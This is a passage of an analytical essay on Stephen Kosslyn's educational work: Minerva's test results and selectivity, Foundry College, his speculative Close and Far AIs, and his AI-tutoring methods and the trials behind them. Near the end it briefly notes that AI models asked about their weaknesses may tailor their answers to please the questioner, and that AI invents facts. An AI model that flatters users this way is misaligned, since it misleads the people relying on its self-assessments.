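Andy Matuschak, in notes on *Active Learning Online*, doubts that ignorance of the principles is the main obstacle for teachers elsewhere. He admires Kosslyn's work, but most of the teachers he has worked with had never seen a good active-learning class and didn't know how to run one from moment to moment. Many also feared losing control. He would have preferred a detailed, annotated transcript of several real classes. Looser (2021), a former Minerva professor, partly agrees in *Let the Learners Drive*. She thinks teachers avoid active learning because students risk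 looking silly and professors risk having the lesson derailed, and she offers practical advice on running such classes.

Matuschak's objection to the guide is a good one, although he found its flowcharts helpful. It applies less to Minerva, which gives its instructors complete lesson plans. If anything, Minerva's experience supports him, because some of its instructors drifted back to lecturing even though they had the principles, the activities and the training.

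### Results and selective admission

Minerva's most impressive results come from the Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA+), a standardized test of critical thinking, problem solving and writing. In a 2017 letter published by Minerva University, Kosslyn wrote that its first-year students had scored in the 95th percentile of first-year students in the fall. Eight months later, he wrote, they scored in the 99th percentile of seniors, with a higher average than the graduating class at any other institution that gave the test. The two percentiles use different comparison groups, so the difference between them doesn't measure improvement. *For-profit claims ‘learning gain’ victory over universities* (Times Higher Education, 2017) compares Minerva's students with final-year students both times, and on that basis they rose from the 78th percentile to the 99th.

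They had therefore outscored most seniors elsewhere before Minerva had taught them much, as one would expect at a university that has accepted fewer than 2 percent of its applicants. Selection doesn't directly explain the gain, because the same students took both tests. But equally able students at another university might also have improved quickly, and some of the improvement may have come from taking the test a second time. An earlier version of the test accounted for selection by comparing seniors' scores with those predicted from their ability at entry. Kosslyn gave no such comparison for Minerva. The first-year courses also focus on the skills the test measures, and Nelson acknowledged that students would not keep improving at the same rate.

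Selection makes the graduation rate even harder to interpret. Cannon and Kosslyn put it at about 90 percent, and College Help Guide's *Minerva University*, using federal data, gives 89 percent within six years. Highly selective American universities often do as well or better without Minerva's methods. Minerva also selects for enthusiasm, because applicants try mock classes before they enroll, and those who want fraternities or sports teams soon drop out of the process. Still, keeping nine in ten students through moves to several countries is an achievement, and the program is demanding. About half the students use counseling or psychological services at some point in their first year, and one graduate recalled getting by on five hours of sleep.

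Harry Lewis, a former dean of Harvard College, doubted that results of this kind could settle the matter. He told Wood that much of education is growing up, which nobody can make more efficient, and that students benefit from being in places where they see scholars at work. Minerva gives its students little chance to see scholars at work, but they do live together, and graduates often say they most valued the community and living in different cities. These were mostly part of Nelson's plan and have little to do with the learning principles.

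Minerva has lasted as an institution, but it has stayed small. It began as a program within the Keck Graduate Institute, an established nonprofit in California, which let it offer accredited degrees from the start. A nonprofit took over the funding from Minerva Project in 2019, and in June 2021 the regional accreditor for the western United States accredited Minerva University in its own right. Nelson hoped in 2014 that each new class would be about double the last for several years, but the university has 637 undergraduates in all, according to the federal data.

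Minerva Project still promotes the teaching method to other institutions, and in January 2025 it used the reprinted chapters to do so. According to Minerva Project's *Minerva University*, an international ranking named the university the world's most innovative for three years in a row. In September 2026, Minerva University (2026) announced three first places in the 2027 U.S. News college rankings. The badge on the announcement is for regional colleges in the West, a category that excludes Harvard, Stanford and the other universities Nelson wanted to lead. Neither ranking directly measures how much students learn.

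### Foundry College

Kosslyn left Minerva in 2018 and founded Foundry College, an online two-year college for working adults. This gave him a chance to test whether his methods worked with students admitted less selectively than Minerva's. The college was for-profit, and Learn Capital, an education investment firm, invested $6 million, according to Foundry College's *Online Two-Year College Secures $6 Million in Funding From Learn Capital* (2018). It aimed to prepare people for "middle-skills" jobs by teaching abilities that are hard to automate, such as critical thinking and problem solving. Classes were to begin in January 2019. The first students would pay nothing for the two years, and later students would pay $1,000 a class, according to Campus Technology's *New 2-Year Online College Promises Future-Proofed Job Skills* (2018).

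Kosslyn kept live online classes at Foundry but changed much else. EdSurge's *New two year online college aims to grow quickly* (2018) reports that he designed each class for up to 200 students, roughly ten times Minerva's limit. Students did all their work in 90-minute sessions, with no homework or advance reading. He called this the "contained classroom". It suited people with jobs and avoided a problem he raised in *Active Learning Online*, that too many students don't do the advance reading a class depends on. Foundry also brought back lectures, alongside debates and other activities, according to HR Dive.

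He also simplified the learning objectives by replacing Minerva's conditions and actions with "hacks" and "heuristics". Hacks are workable but inelegant solutions, such as the five-paragraph essay, and heuristics are procedures that often, but not always, work. He hoped students would learn to recognize a situation, recall the right technique and apply it with as little effort as possible.

In March 2020, as the pandemic closed campuses, Foundry College (2020) began offering its online classroom, the Forge, to other institutions. The same month it announced six-course certificate programs. Four courses taught professional skills, such as clear communication and working with others, and the other two led to a credential in project management or in Salesforce, a widely used business software.

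It is unclear what happened to Foundry after that, or whether it ever obtained the regional accreditation it had planned to seek. By 2024 Kosslyn was running another company, Active Learning Sciences, and the biographical note to his article with Cannon does not mention Foundry. The college doesn't appear to have published any test scores or completion rates, so it is unknown how well his methods work with students admitted less selectively.

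## From thinking machines to learning with AI

Kosslyn began his career by writing computer programs to explain how people think. In 2015, while he was dean at Minerva, Edge published his short essay *Another Kind Of Diversity*, about machines that might think for themselves. A diverse group of people brings more ideas to a hard problem, and he argued that AIs could add to that diversity, especially if they differed from one another as well as from us.

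### Close AIs and Far AIs

Kosslyn imagined a range of AIs, from "Close AIs", which think roughly as humans do, to "Far AIs", which think in ways humans cannot fathom. He expected Close AIs to help people directly. The intellectuals among them, he suggested, might have an existential crisis and wonder whether they existed only to use electricity and give off heat. They would need a purpose, and an obvious one would be to raise "the consciousness and sensitivity of the human race". This is more a hope than an argument, because machines that thought like people could choose any of the purposes people choose, and most people don't devote their lives to improving humanity.

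Far AIs would help indirectly, by giving people something to observe. Kosslyn started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. Lions hunt fast animals through tall grass, while humans manipulate objects with their hands, so the two species organize the world differently. A lion's words might refer to concepts that people couldn't easily grasp, and so might a Far AI's.

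His main example was mathematics. Realists think mathematical concepts exist independently of us, while constructivists, as he used the word, think people invent them to deal with particular problems. Kosslyn proposed putting some AIs in places like the surface of the moon, where fine dust gets into everything, or the bottom of an ocean trench, under enormous pressure. They would educate themselves without human guidance or contact. He argued that if they still developed the same mathematics as we did, this would be evidence against constructivism.

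The test is ingenious, but a constructivist could reasonably reply that a machine coping with dust or water pressure still has to count, measure and predict, so it might well invent similar tools for similar jobs. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately, which doesn't show that eyes exist independently of animals. The machine's designers would also have built human mathematics into its hardware and learning methods. If the AIs developed different mathematics, that wouldn't settle much either, because a realist could say that they had discovered a different part of mathematics.

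Kosslyn also assumed that people could observe how Far AIs use mathematics, which is a large assumption given the example of the lion. Observers would most easily recognize whatever resembled their own mathematics, which would bias the test towards agreement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses a related difficulty in a 2026 episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. She suggests studying AI with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, and cites as a warning Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his questioners gave without knowing it.

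Kosslyn's test needs an AI system that has had no exposure to human mathematics. The systems behind the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 can't supply the evidence he wanted, because their developers trained them on human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. When such a system proves a theorem in terms that mathematicians recognize, it may just be using concepts it learned from their work.

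Kosslyn said people should let Far AIs develop freely, but only "with appropriate safeguards on their disposition towards humans". He did not say what the safeguards would be, and it is hard to see how they would fit the experiment. The AIs have to develop without human contact, yet someone has to shape their attitude to people beforehand and check that it lasts, which would be especially difficult in minds that people cannot understand.

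### From automation to an AI company

By 2019 Kosslyn was running Foundry College, and his interest in AI had become more practical. In *Are You Developing Skills That Won't Be Automated?*, an article for Harvard Business Review that year, he expected machines to take over repetitive and routine jobs, such as stocking warehouses, driving trucks and reading X-rays, but he was more interested in which parts of the remaining jobs machines would do. He concluded that schools should teach students not only to use technology, for example by coding, but also to do what technology "will not be doing soon". He thought "soft skills" was probably the wrong name for these abilities, since they are the hardest to understand and systematize.

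He soon changed his view of which abilities these were. Foundry had counted critical thinking and problem solving among them. In October 2023 he said in The Korea Herald's *In 5 years, diverse employment opportunities will emerge in digital age* that AI was really good at critical and creative thinking, if students knew what to ask. By 2025, in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#15 Stephen Kosslyn*, he was asking what people should concentrate on if AI can do much of this thinking for them. He was right to change his mind, but he had to do so within about five years, so his current list calls for caution.

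In between, he had started Active Learning Sciences. By his account, Foundry ran for a few years until a buyer took it over. Kosslyn writes that he came to think he could do more by teaching teachers than by teaching students, so the new company designs programs, courses and single classes for other institutions. The company description published with *What is active learning?* (Kosslyn, 2022) covers science-based teaching and does not mention AI. It dates from November 15, 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

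Kosslyn had built neural networks decades earlier, but he came to appreciate generative AI when he first experimented with ChatGPT, according to a summary of another podcast interview, Beyond the Prompt's *How AI Transforms Learning* (2024). He noticed that it could pause and wait for the user to answer, so each step of an exercise could depend on what the learner had just said. Without AI, a course designer would have to anticipate the possible answers and write a response to each. By 2025 he described the company as "entirely AI oriented".

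Kosslyn's *Active Learning with AI* (2023) is for teachers and course designers and has many step-by-step examples of exercises and lesson plans. It uses the five principles from his 2020 guide to online teaching. His *Learning to Flourish in the Age of AI* (2024) is for a wider audience and covers critical thinking, creative problem solving, emotional intelligence, leadership and life goals.

Kosslyn has a commercial interest in these ideas, because his company sells the kind of teaching he recommends. This was easy to miss in his interview with The Korea Herald, which introduced him as a former Harvard dean. He was in Seoul for a forum hosted by Taejae University, a new online university modeled on Minerva, and pointed to Taejae as a possible leader in changing Korean education. He later said his company had helped build a new university in Seoul, apparently Taejae.

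In the same interview he predicted that AI would reduce Korean families' reliance on private lessons and ease the competition for medical school, with changes visible within five years. Students who learn with AI, he said, "no longer compete with anybody". They may not compete in class, but they would still compete for a limited number of medical school places, which better tutoring would not increase. Kosslyn expected students to want those places less because AI would create many other jobs offering status and wealth. His prediction about medical school therefore depends on changes in the job market that a good AI tutor would do little to bring about.

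### The Cognitive Amplifier Loop

Kosslyn builds the 2024 book around the Cognitive Amplifier Loop, a procedure for working with an AI. The user starts with a goal, which can be vague, and writes a prompt for it. If the AI's output isn't good enough, the user revises the prompt, or sometimes the goal itself, and tries again. Once the result is close, the user finishes it by hand.

One of the book's examples is a salesperson who wants to become a manager in human resources. She tells the AI about her background and the job she wants, and asks what skills and knowledge she would need. The AI can answer in as much detail as she likes, down to individual competencies. She then has to decide whether the answer is convincing and whether she is willing to do that much work. She can change the prompt to ask about a competency that is unclear, or change the goal and ask about a less senior post if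 the list is too daunting.

In Beyond the Prompt, Kosslyn prefers "amplifier" to "collaborator" or "co-pilot" because an AI has no goals or understanding of its own, and the user supplies the purpose and the judgment. By contrast, the Close AIs he imagined in a 2015 essay wanted a purpose and might even choose one for themselves. The two views are compatible, since the essay was about possible future machines and the loop is for current ones, but his later claims about what AI is are much more modest.

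An amplifier can also make up for people's limitations. Kosslyn thinks critical thinking is a couple of dozen separate skills, and the book lists them in a table more than a page long. Nobody can easily keep the whole table in mind, so he gives it to the AI and has it help him apply the categories. He told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that after doing this a few times, users begin to recognize the different kinds of critical thinking for themselves.

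Kosslyn also used ChatGPT to find out what motivates him. He gave it a review of the scientific literature on motivation and had it describe a situation where each factor would matter, one at a time. He rated how motivated he would be in each situation, on what he remembered as a four-point scale. ChatGPT's resulting profile suggested that autonomy and control mattered a great deal to him, probably more than connection with other people. Kosslyn thought this was pretty accurate. One of the podcast's hosts had tried the same exercise and said much the same about his own profile.

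Kosslyn advises checking whether such a profile "rings true". He compares this with flipping a coin over a hard decision and noticing how you feel about the result. That feeling may help with a decision, where it is part of what you want to know, but it is a poor check on a personality profile because people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves. The loop depends on the user's judgment at nearly every step, so it works badly when that judgment is unreliable.

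It also depends on what the user already knows. Kosslyn dislikes the return to handwritten exams to stop students from cheating with AI. He says life is an open-book exam and students should learn to use the tools they will have. One of the hosts replied that students who rely on ChatGPT for everything may never develop the basic skills they need to use it well. Kosslyn agreed completely and added that they need foundational knowledge too. He thereby conceded a good deal to the teachers he was criticizing, since an exam without AI is one way to check whether students have that foundation.

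### Dynamic Personalized Learning

The loop is for people who direct their own work. For teaching, Kosslyn proposed a method in which the AI directs more of the work. He presented it in a 2024 talk and set it out in a 2025 paper with Elizabeth Callaghan and David Green. In *Dynamic Personalized Learning*, the summary of that talk, Kosslyn calls the method "dynamic" because the AI gives feedback and adjusts the level, pace and content in real time, and "personalized" because it adapts the material to each learner's needs, interests and background.

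The method has two phases. The teacher or designer first uploads the learning objectives and the rubrics for grading them. The AI uses these to interview learners about what they already know and give them a tutorial on the rest. In the second phase, it sets an exercise in which learners have to apply the material. It monitors their performance throughout and adjusts its teaching. Learners can also meet regularly for group projects, which Kosslyn says encourage deeper learning and help them bond.

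His company adds a short opening video, generally AI-generated, with something counterintuitive to make students curious. At the start of each course, students also fill in a questionnaire about their hobbies, favorite foods and movies, and dream vacations, and the AI uses the answers in its examples and analogies. Kosslyn thinks this could motivate students who see no point in a subject, and it would be very hard for one teacher to do for a whole class.

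He also hopes AI will help with transfer, the problem that Minerva was trying to solve. Beyond the Prompt refers to a well-known experiment in which people have to work out how to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Even after reading about a general who divides his army and sends it along several roads to attack a fortress, fewer than 30 percent of people apply the same principle to the tumor unless someone prompts them. Kosslyn suggests that an AI can give learners more varied examples and guide them towards the underlying principle. Varied examples may well help, but guidance is more doubtful because, like the instructions in Minerva's assignments, it spares learners the hardest step.

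The talk summary describes all this without reporting any results. The best evidence on whether it works comes from other people's trials.

### Trials of AI tutors

That evidence is mixed. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, some studies have found that chatbot tutors backfire because students rely on them too much and don't absorb the material. Even students using tutors designed not to give away answers have not consistently done better than students learning without AI. These findings support the host's worry about basic skills and count against any general claim that AI tutoring works, though Kosslyn's method, with its exercises and rubrics, is more structured than an ordinary chatbot.

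A more encouraging trial tested something close to one part of his proposal. *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (Barshay, 2026) describes a University of Pennsylvania team's work with close to 800 Taiwanese high school students learning the programming language Python. All of them used the same AI tutor, which did not give away answers. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed series of practice problems that went from easy to hard. For the other half, the tutor continuously adjusted the series to each student.

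The students with personalized problems scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, according to two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. By some estimates, the gain equals six to nine months of additional learning, though Bastani warns that the conversion is hard to make precisely. Even a small gain is worthwhile because the personalization took no extra teaching time or work from teachers.

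The trial supports Kosslyn's idea of adjusting practice to each learner. But since both groups had the AI tutor, it doesn't show whether students learn more with a tutor than without one. The researchers changed the sequence of problems but not the explanations, so the trial provides no evidence that examples based on hobbies or favorite movies help students learn. Python exercises usually have answers that a computer can check. Judging what a student needs next would probably be harder for an AI in negotiation or leadership, which are closer to what Kosslyn wants to teach.

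### Open-ended problems

Kosslyn believes people still have an advantage over AI in open-ended situations, where nobody knows in advance which factors will matter and the meaning of a new factor depends on the context. His example of such a factor is the release of ChatGPT. He likes the political scientist Gary King's line that AI is good at interpolating but not at extrapolating. Kosslyn says AI appears to work by matching patterns, so it has trouble when something breaks the pattern, though he adds that nobody really knows what happens inside these networks.

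One of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast hosts objected that ChatGPT can criticize a Donald Trump speech from Heraclitus's perspective, a combination it has probably never seen. Kosslyn replied that this is still interpolation, because the AI finds associations that the two subjects share. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, since one can describe almost any new idea as a combination of old ones. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are a more serious problem for King's line, because proving something that mathematicians could not prove before usually takes more than filling gaps between known proofs.

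They don't refute Kosslyn's narrower claim. A mathematical problem has a fixed goal, and others can check the proof, whereas someone deciding whom to marry has neither advantage. But his evidence for the claim is weak. He has asked AI models about their weaknesses and found that they tend to concede this one, though he admits their answers may be tailored to please him. He relies more on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who linked hunches to an area at the front of the brain that combines emotion with thought, and found that damage there impairs hunches. Damasio's work is good evidence that people need emotion to make decisions, but not that machines do. People also often handle unforeseen events badly. A fair test would give people and current AI models the same open-ended problems and compare how well they do. Kosslyn limits the claim to current AIs, and he made it in 2024 and 2025, so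 it may already be out of date.

In the 2025 interview, he discussed everyday dangers of AI. He said that it invents facts and that its advice can sound compelling when it is merely glib. He called it unfortunate that some lecturers let AI grade papers. He thought a human therapist was still much better than an AI at interpreting what people say, although AI could help someone identify and reframe negative thoughts. He expected the same person to use AI well for things they care about and as a shortcut when they feel lazy. He did not discuss catastrophic risk or regulation, or return to the safeguards he had asked for in 2015.
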